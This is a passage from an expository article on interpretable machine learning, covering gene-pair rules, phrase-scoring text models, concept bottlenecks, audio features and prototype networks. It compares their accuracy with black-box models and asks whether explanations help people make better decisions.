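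For some diseases, no such rule seems to exist. The best pair for telling apart two kinds of heart muscle disease correctly classified only 74% of 194 patients. Edelman and colleagues think the two conditions may overlap, or that doctors don't diagnose them reliably.

*Accurate molecular classification of cancer using simple rules* reports a rule that distinguishes two kinds of leukaemia using only one of 7,129 genes, by checking whether gene number 4847 has a value above 994. The rule came from 38 patients and was right for 31 of 34 others. A threshold can work here because gene 4847 is the same gene in every patient, whereas pixel 4847 has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next.

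Comparing two genes has a further advantage, which the white shirt and the wall also showed. Laboratories and machines differ in how high their readings are. In this invented example, the second laboratory's readings are half as high:

| Patient | Gene A | Gene B | "A above 6" | "A above B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, first laboratory | 8 | 5 | healthy | healthy |
| Ill, first laboratory | 4 | 7 | ill | ill |
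| Healthy, second laboratory | 4 | 2.5 | ill | healthy |
| Ill, second laboratory | 2 | 3.5 | ill | ill |

The comparison holds as long as the change affects both genes in the same way. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research*, tried eight gene pair methods on tuberculosis. They developed the models on blood samples from 147 people and tested them on 106 people from another collection. The models used between 2 and 30 genes and correctly classified 85–95% of the new people.

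Several pairs can also vote. On 19 cancer datasets, the voting version was about as accurate as support vector machines, a standard black-box method, and it beat ordinary decision trees (*Simple decision rules for classifying human cancers from gene expression profiles*, 2005). The advantage over trees is expected, since a tree of axis-aligned splits needs many splits to approximate "A above B". The method is still in use. *Robust predictors for drug response of patients with acute myeloid leukemia* limits it to at most 15 pairs. *The Landmark Series* describes a trial that uses a 16-gene classifier to choose chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer.

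A short rule about genes can still mislead readers. When Edelman and colleagues deleted the best gene pair and searched again, they found other accurate pairs, though accuracy declined as they deleted more. The GIST rule is therefore one of many that fit the data, and it doesn't show that OBSCN and PRUNE2 cause the difference between the tumours.

### Why a rule about one word fails

The usual way to turn text into a table is to give every word a column that records whether the word is present. A tree trained on film reviews might then learn "IF the review contains 'good', THEN positive".

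| Invented review | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is good | positive | positive |
| The acting is not good | positive | negative |
| Not a good film | positive | negative |
| The acting is superb | negative | positive |

A second test for the word "not" would catch both negative reviews, but it would also label "Good, and not too long" as negative. The table doesn't record word order, so shuffling the words of a review changes nothing, just as shuffling pixels changes nothing for a tree.

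Giving the phrase "not good" its own column fixes the second review but not the third, where another word separates "not" from "good". It also doesn't help the model interpret "not great". Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, point out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. In one dataset of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appeared only once. A tree needs a separate test for each phrasing of the same idea, much as it needed a separate rule for each position of the bar.

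### Using a language model only during training

Singh and colleagues let a language model supply the missing knowledge about phrases, then remove it before anyone uses the classifier. Their additive model works like this:

1. Split each text into words and short phrases.
2. Run each phrase separately through BERT, a language model that turns it into a list of numbers φ. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
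3. Add up the lists for all the phrases in the text, and fit a single list of weights w that predicts the label from the total.
4. Multiply each phrase's list by the weights. This gives the phrase one fixed score, which goes into a dictionary.

The score of a text is then a constant plus the scores of its phrases:

$$\text{score} = \beta + \sum_i w \cdot \varphi(\text{phrase}_i).$$

In this invented example, the lists have only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is zero:

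| Phrase | Its list | Score | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8, 0.1 | 1.5 | yes |
| great | 1.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| not | 0.0, 0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| not good | −0.9, 0.6 | −2.4 | yes |
| not great | −0.8, 0.7 | −2.3 | no |

"Not good" scores −0.5 + 1.5 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the model classifies it as negative. "Not great" scores −0.8, which is also negative, although the phrase never appeared in training. The model applies the same weights to every phrase, just as a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image.

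The table compares this model with one that learns a separate weight for each phrase and with a version of BERT trained on the whole texts.

| Task | Separate weights | Scores from BERT's lists | BERT itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

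The additive model closes about half of the gap on the first three tasks and little of it on the tweets. BERT is small by today's standards, so the gap to the best black box is probably larger now. Singh and colleagues also tried using the additive model for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest. Average accuracy was only half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone.

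This is nearly the text version of a BagNet, which scores image patches separately and averages the scores. Text has an advantage because phrases recur exactly, while patches of photographs almost never do. "Not good" has the same score in every review, so a person can look it up before the model is used. People can also judge whether a phrase's score makes sense. The scores for words and two-word phrases had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.39 for separately learned weights. For three-word phrases that the model hadn't been trained on, the correlation was 0.71.

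The dictionary is far too long to read in full, since SST2 alone has tens of thousands of two-word phrases. But a reader can check the prediction for a ten-word sentence by adding 19 numbers, one for each word and each pair of adjacent words. The model still can't connect words that are far apart, so it would probably misclassify "The trailer was good, but the film had none of its charm".

Trees can make such connections, and Singh and colleagues improved them in a different way. Their method first uses ordinary CART to pick the best phrase for a test, such as "not good". It then asks GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and drops any that would make the split less pure. The finished test might check whether a text contains "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull". Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, and the average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5,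 compared with 1.3 for random pairings.

The longer tests improved single trees, sometimes only slightly, but the trees were still less accurate than the additive models. Trees did better in a few special cases. In one experiment, the models predicted activity in a person's brain from the words they had just heard in a story. At two places in the brain, the response seemed to require both "says" and a word such as "me" or "you", not necessarily next to each other. A tree can test for one and then the other, which a model that only adds up the effects of separate phrases can't do.

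### Concept models for text

A language model can also stay in use to answer questions about each text. For a film review, the questions might be "Does the reviewer recommend the film?" and "Does the reviewer praise the acting?", and a short tree could classify the review from the answers. This approach handles phrases like "not good" easily, but every answer comes from a black box. Stammer and colleagues explain that one such design, TBM, finds its concepts by showing a language model the texts that the classifier got wrong.

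Their own concept bottleneck, ANYBOTTLE, also works on text. As with images, it picks concepts from a sparse autoencoder one at a time to match a black-box teacher model, but the language model Gemma replaces the image encoder. Gemma turns each word (or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that also reflects the words before it, so "good" after "not" gets a different list from "good" alone. A concept's value for a text is its highest activation on any word. To pick the next concept, the software takes the texts where the chosen concepts match the teacher worst, finds words that the teacher relied on but the chosen concepts don't capture, and selects from the concepts active on those words.

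Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested this on classifying news by topic and sentences from medical abstracts by role, such as describing methods or results. They also tried a weaker teacher, a language model that names the class without training on the task.

| Task | Teacher | Concepts | Accuracy | Accuracy with all active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | trained | 94 | 90.4% | 90.4% (31,477 concepts) |
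| Medical sentences | trained | 100 | 76.0% | 73.6% (25,893) |
| News | untrained | 30 | 70.5% | 88.3% (9,710) |
| Medical sentences | untrained | 23 | 43.8% | 70.9% (7,853) |

About a hundred concepts work as well as tens of thousands when the teacher model is trained. Because the software is designed only to match the teacher, it stops too early when the teacher is poor, and it will copy any shortcut the teacher uses.

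A hundred concepts are few enough to read, but their descriptions are only partly accurate. To test them, one language model described each concept from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict the concept's activation on new texts. The correlation with the true activation was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical sentences, so the descriptions account for roughly a quarter of the variation. With the untrained teacher, the correlations were 0.15 or lower. A concept that is active on the word "good" may also depend on a "not" several words earlier, just as a ProtoPNet box can depend on pixels outside it.

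Concept bottleneck language models apply the same idea to text by predicting named concepts before each next word, so a person can change the text by raising or lowering a concept's predicted value. But the next word depends on far more than any list of named concepts can cover, so these models generally need a side channel of unnamed features, which makes such corrections less effective, as it does for images.

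### Turning sound into something a rule can test

A digital recording is a list of thousands of pressure readings per second. Playing the same note a fraction of a millisecond later changes nearly all of them. For example, a tone might have four readings per cycle: 0, 1, 0, −1. The first reading can be any of these values, depending on when the recording starts, so testing it barely helps identify the tone.

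The remedy is to measure how strongly a frequency is present, whatever its timing. The software multiplies the readings by two patterns a quarter of a cycle apart, adds up each set of products, and squares and adds the two sums:

$$E = \Big(\sum_t x_t \cos \omega t\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_t x_t \sin \omega t\Big)^2.$$

| Recording | Readings | Sum with 1, 0, −1, 0 | Sum with 0, 1, 0, −1 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
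| Tone | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Same tone, one reading later | −1, 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Same tone, two readings later | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Tone one octave higher | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"IF the energy is above 2, THEN this tone is present" is a readable rule that works, though in practice one would divide by the total energy because louder recordings have more of it. People who read EEGs use similar quantities, such as the strength of the rhythm between 8 and 12 cycles per second, which typically rises when a relaxed person closes their eyes. A decision tree can use these numbers like any others in a table. As with face detection, someone has to know in advance which quantities matter.

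Repeating the calculation for many frequencies and short stretches of time gives a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Image networks can process it, but some of their assumptions fit sound badly. Moving a shape along the time axis changes only when the sound occurs, while moving it along the frequency axis changes the pitch. Overlapping sounds also add together, whereas solid objects hide what is behind them, so a patch that contains a bird's call may also contain traffic noise.

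### What is a prototype when there is nothing to look at?

A prototype network can compare patches of a spectrogram the same way ProtoPNet compares patches of a photograph. After projection, each prototype corresponds to a short section of a real recording, which the user can play. For an EEG, the software can draw the matching stretch of the signal, but only a trained reader is likely to see what two stretches have in common.

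Few researchers have tried this. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 were about images, four about sequences, two about text and one about sound. They argue that the field lacks a clear idea of what a prototype should be outside images. In photographs, a prototype is roughly any part that a person could name, although the right size is uncertain because a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing. For language, they cite conditions from linguistics under which a typical example is a complete affirmative statement in the active voice. The phrase "not good" is neither complete nor affirmative, but it may be the part of a review that determines how the review is classified.

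Combining several signals makes this harder. MMPNet, a model in the survey, learns prototypes that are patterns over time across several kinds of data. According to Elhadri and colleagues, these prototypes can't be converted back into a form people can interpret. The model compares new cases with stored patterns, but users can't judge whether a match makes sense.

Concept models should be easier to adapt to such data because a concept needs only a score and a reliable name, and a phrase like "spikes on the left side" can name one without a picture. Stammer and colleagues expect their method to work on a new kind of data given a suitable encoder and a pool of concepts, but they tested it only on images and text.

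## What is gained and lost by replacing a black box?

On photographs, the most accurate interpretable models come within about two percentage points of the accuracy of a black box with the same encoder. Their benefits to people are harder to establish. Explanations can make an expert faster, but there is less evidence that they help people notice when a model is wrong. A person can follow only the last steps of most of these models, because the encoder is as opaque as before.

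### The supposed trade-off

Rudin argues that an accurate model doesn't have to be complicated, and her main evidence comes from tabular data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it again. The most accurate models the team found were sparse ones.

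A second example is COMPAS, a commercial formula that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than the three-rule list that CORELS learned from Florida court data. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. She doubts that anyone could fairly draw such a curve by comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

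Rudin and colleagues offer an explanation for why simple models do so well on tabular data. For many problems, a large number of models may have nearly the lowest possible error. The larger this group, the more likely it is to include one that people can read.

Rudin originally made a more cautious claim for images, that designers can build "some forms of interpretability" into a network without losing accuracy. The later survey claims that many methods make vision models substantially more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. But it also accepts that making a model sparser almost always reduces accuracy, particularly when the model is very small.

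So the claim can't apply to every readable model. Nobody has found a short list of pixel rules that competes with a neural network on photographs. For images, it can only apply to partially interpretable models, which keep an encoder and make just the later steps readable.

### Accuracy with the same encoder

The table compares such models with black boxes. For DINOv2, a vision foundation model, the black box is a single linear layer on top of the unchanged encoder.

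| Encoder | Model | What a person can read | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Black box | – | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPool | prototypes | 79.4% | – |
| ResNet-50 | PIP-Net | prototypes | 82.0% | – |
| ResNet-50 | QPM | five features per class | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50 | B-cos | contribution of each pixel | – | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Concept bottleneck | named concepts | 72.8% | – |
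| DINOv2 | Black box | – | 87.9% | – |
| DINOv2 | DINO-QPM | five features per class | 88.3% | – |

Norrenbrock and colleagues measured the first four models in one set of experiments, so those rows are the most comparable. The B-cos figure comes from older work by Böhle and colleagues (2023), in which an ordinary ResNet-50 also scored 76.1%. The concept bottleneck figure comes from *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), and the DINOv2 results come from *DINO-QPM*.

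These results mostly support Rudin's cautious claim. The B-cos network loses 0.2 points and QPM loses 1.5 to 1.9. On the birds, QPM makes about 87 more mistakes in 5,794 test photographs. The prototype models lose 4.6 and 7.2 points. The concept bottleneck is about 14 points below the black box in the first row, but this comparison is rough because the two results come from different experiments.

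Shortening the final layer lowers accuracy much more if the encoder stays the same. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the black box's features and uses an average of five per class. It reached 78.0% accuracy on the birds and 58.0% on ImageNet. QPM selects its features differently and then retrains the encoder to suit them, which recovers about 16 of the 18 points lost on ImageNet.

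Accuracy counts only a model's first choice, and QPM's probabilities are clearly worse than the black box's. In their later work on MonoQPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues report the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct label. This average can be converted back into a typical probability:

$$p_{\text{typical}} = e^{-\text{average of } (-\log p)}.$$

| | Black box, average | QPM, average | Black box, typical p | QPM, typical p |
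|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.53 | 0.69 | 59% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 1.35 | 38% | 26% |

This matters if a user wants to know how sure the model is or which other labels are plausible. Splitting QPM's features into separate concepts left these averages almost unchanged, but it made the wrong labels seem less plausible. On the birds, they seemed slightly less plausible than they did for the black box. On ImageNet, they still seemed about three times as plausible by this measure as they did for the black box.

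Another drawback is that QPM requires solving a large optimisation problem, which usually took less than four hours for the bird and car collections and about 11 hours for ImageNet. Rudin and colleagues write that building an interpretable model tends to reveal problems in the data, which delays the model's use but improves it. Rudin also points out that a company charging for each prediction could lose its income if customers could use three published rules instead.

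### Why the comparisons are often unfair

The choice of encoder can affect accuracy far more than the choice of interpretable model. *DINO-QPM* tested the same method on several encoders without retraining them. The method identified 88.3% of the birds with DINOv2 but only 37.1% with a similarly sized encoder from the original DINO series. Within the DINOv2 series, a smaller encoder gave 83.4% and a larger one 86.5%. A new interpretable model can therefore beat an older black box because it uses a modern encoder, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

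Cropping the photographs to the bird also makes the task easier.

| | Cropped | Not cropped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 black box | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| QPM with ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 82.9% |

The black box is better in both columns, but comparing a cropped result for QPM with an uncropped result for the black box would make QPM look 1.2 points better.

Differences in training are another problem, even between experiments that use the same encoder and cropped images of birds. PIP-Net scored 82.0% when tested by Norrenbrock and colleagues but 74.0% when tested by Schlinge and colleagues, and ProtoPool scored 79.4% and 67.3%. Schlinge and colleagues weren't aiming for the highest accuracy, and they gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 grid instead of the original 28 by 28. These differences of 8 and 12 points are larger than the gap between either model and the black box in the first table.

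The accuracy of a black box also depends on how it was trained. The standard ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet with its older weights and 80.9% with its newer ones. A fair test has to give the black box and its replacement the same training, including any pretraining on other images. Norrenbrock and colleagues allowed only ImageNet pretraining for every model. This put ProtoPool at a disadvantage because its published version used an encoder trained on wildlife photographs, but it fell short of its published accuracy even with that encoder.

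In the DINOv2 rows, DINO-QPM beats a weak black-box baseline by 0.4 points. DINO-QPM trains an additional small network between the encoder and the final layer, while the black box trains only the final layer. The paper's black box also scores lower than the one originally reported for DINOv2, because that one used more of the encoder's output. With ordinary dense weights, DINO-QPM scored only 78.1%, ten points below the sparse version. Part of the sparse version's gain came from a penalty on scattered activity, which made the features concentrate on the bird. In this case, the constraints that made the model easier to read also seem to have made it more accurate.

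The number of concepts in a concept model's list also affects its accuracy. According to *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on three image collections rises with the number of concepts and levels off at around 300, though 50 already give reasonable results. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) found that the standard version, which uses the most concepts, was the most accurate on every dataset, while its sparse version did poorly. In *FaCT*, accuracy on ImageNet also rose with the number of concepts active in each image.

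A list of concepts can be so long that it no longer constrains the model. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* reports 77–80% on ImageNet for concept models with several encoders, which would match or beat the older ResNet-50. But these models use 3,545 concepts, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 learned features. The concept scores can therefore preserve nearly all the information in the features, whatever the concepts are named. People are also unlikely to read 3,545 scores to understand one prediction.

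### Do people make better decisions?

More trust in a model isn't always an improvement. Rudin and colleagues argue that an interpretable model should let people decide whether to trust it. An explanation should therefore help people accept the model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 scans and is right about 80 of them. A doctor looks at each answer and either accepts it or chooses the opposite. The following numbers are invented:

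| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 82 |
| Convincing but uninformative | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94 | 78 |
| Informative | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 | 91 |

Doctors given the second explanation agree with the model most often and make the worst diagnoses. That explanation might still rank first in a survey of how much the doctors trusted the model. A useful study has to count the doctors' decisions separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

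HIVE, a framework that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite it, along with the tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, as evidence that the similarities prototype models compute differ from those people see. Schlinge and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from research on users, in which people understand the same explanation differently and confirmation bias makes them look for evidence that supports their existing beliefs. Because this makes it hard for people to guess the correct prediction from an explanation, Schlinge and colleagues consider prototype models not yet reliable enough to support human decisions.

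Confirmation bias is a particular problem for prototypes. When a model labels a bird a "clay-colored sparrow" and shows its brown wing next to another brown wing, users need some effort to ask whether the wing would have matched ten other sparrows just as well. Also showing the matches for the second most likely species might help, but it doubles what users have to look at.

If radiologists read mammograms, or neurologists read EEGs, first alone and then with an interpretable model, any improvement could come from the model's answer rather than its explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, a study needs a comparison group that gets the answer without the explanation.

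The study of retinal photographs by Djoumessi and colleagues made this comparison. Adding the boxes to the BagNet's answer saved the ophthalmologists about seven minutes per 100 images, a real benefit in a screening programme. But it did not noticeably improve their decisions, at least in this small study.

Schlinge and colleagues also mention a prototype model for breast cancer whose developers emphasise that people accept its visual explanations. Acceptance matters, since the Michigan doctors refused a chart they didn't understand even though it sorted patients better. But acceptance reflects users' confidence more than the model's accuracy. A model can be popular in a hospital for years without anyone checking whether its explanations ever helped a doctor correctly overrule it.

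An interpretable model may help people more when they are improving it than when they are using it. In Rudin's electricity project, for example, the benefit came from finding errors in the data. Knowing what a model leaves out can also be useful. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime was, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves this out, whereas anyone could see the omission if the model were a list of three rules.

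### The encoder is still a black box

The main objection to these models is that they explain only the easy part of the computation. In QPM, a person can follow the addition of five numbers for each class, but the 50-layer network that computes those numbers is no easier to understand than before. Prototype models, concept models and trees built on learned features have the same problem.

QPM's results strengthen the objection. The final step became short with little loss of accuracy partly because retraining moved more of the classification into the encoder. In an extreme case, the encoder could identify the species by itself and output one number for each, and the final layer would only have to pick the largest. That model would be perfectly sparse but would explain nothing about how it identified the species. QPM guards against this by making its classes share 50 features.

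Defenders can reply that a person can check a feature without knowing how it was extracted. A doctor who doesn't know how the blood pressure monitor works can still use the heart-attack tree, because they can measure the pressure again if the number looks wrong. Similarly, a person can look at the bird and see whether it has a crest, even if they don't understand how the network detected one.

This is a good reply when the feature is visible and has a clear meaning. QPM distinguishes two similar species, the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird, by a feature that responds to a red eye. According to the attributes people marked in the CUB photographs, these species differ only in the eye. DINO-QPM distinguishes Brewer's blackbirds from rusty blackbirds partly by the beak, which birdwatchers also use. A person can check both distinctions against a field guide without knowing about neural networks.

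Checking can also reveal serious mistakes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a model that uses six concepts to tell two species of sparrow apart. The table shows its results for four of these concepts on 59 test photographs. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Concept | Found when present | Wrongly found when absent | Correct overall |
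|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | 23 of 30 | 5 of 29 | 80% |
| Buff breast | 28 of 29 | 14 of 30 | 75% |
| Striped breast | 29 of 30 | 25 of 29 | 56% |
| Brown crown | 9 of 30 | 9 of 29 | 49% |

The model predicts a striped breast in 54 of the 59 photographs, and its predictions about the crown are no better than chance. A user who looked at a few birds would soon stop relying on those two concepts. When the final step received the correct concepts, it identified all 59 birds. So all the errors came from the step that predicts the concepts, which nobody can follow, but a person could correct them by looking at the bird.

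One limit is that the labels, like the standard ones for CUB, probably describe the species and not the individual bird, since each of the four concepts is present in 29 or 30 of the 59 photographs. A user can't confirm a label for the breast if the sparrow has its back to the camera.

The check requires the user to recognise what the feature stands for, which is difficult when many classes share it. On ImageNet, QPM uses 50 features for 1,000 classes, with five features per class, so an average feature serves 100 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that no person could name one property equally important to 100 classes. Many features also combine several concepts, as MonoQPM showed, so a user who sees a highlighted headlight may be unable to tell whether the feature means "headlight", "round" or "shiny".

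The score must also depend on what the user checks. Saralajew and colleagues found that concept scores can leak information about the species, and prototype models can identify birds by their similarity to cars. In either case, a user could agree that the bird has a red body and still be wrong about why the model chose the species.

Highlighting a sensible part of the image doesn't solve this problem. *DINO-QPM* measures the share of highlighted activity that falls on the bird, which was 95.0% for the main model and 42.6% for the black box. Another version took its features from a summary of the whole image and computed its maps separately. Those maps were less faithful, because they had no direct connection to the features that determined the prediction, yet they scored higher than the main model's, at 99.2%.

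Even in the main version, a patch can contain information from elsewhere in the image, because the transformer mixes information between patches. The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the average patch and the summary of the whole image for the best encoder, but only 0.02 for a larger encoder that was 1.8 points less accurate. The researchers think the larger encoder's patches may contain too little information about the rest of the image. If so, the model is more accurate when a patch on the beak also describes other parts of the photograph, but a highlighted beak is then a less reliable explanation.

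A user can test the connection by changing the image. If the model is supposed to recognise a cowbird by its red eye, covering the eye should lower that feature's score, and covering the tail shouldn't. This test doesn't show how the encoder works, but it is better evidence than just checking that the eye is red. BagNets provide part of this evidence by design because each score depends only on a small patch, but this restriction loses some accuracy.

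### When interpretability matters little

Rudin and colleagues, leading advocates of interpretable models, don't recommend them for everything. They say interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as choosing advertisements. They also exclude cases where the explanation would be trivial and the model is completely reliable. Their example is a model that finds no lesion in a mammogram, since there is nothing to point to.

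That example depends heavily on the model being "completely reliable". If the model misses a tumour, "there is no lesion" is a trivial explanation of a serious mistake. A hospital would need very strong evidence of reliability before it could do without an explanation, and with that evidence, an explanation would add little.

A third exception, which seems more useful in practice, is that interpretability is probably unnecessary when people can check or change the result afterwards. For example, when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, a doctor can see whether the outline is right and redraw it if it isn't. A self-driving car is different because nobody can correct its vision system's output after a crash, and investigators would need to know what went wrong.

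By this standard, many image classifiers can remain black boxes. Someone sorting holiday photographs can easily see that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog. A doctor can't see so easily whether a mole is malignant, but may be able to judge whether its border is irregular or its colour uneven. Readable intermediate steps are most valuable in cases like this, where people can check the evidence more easily than the answer.
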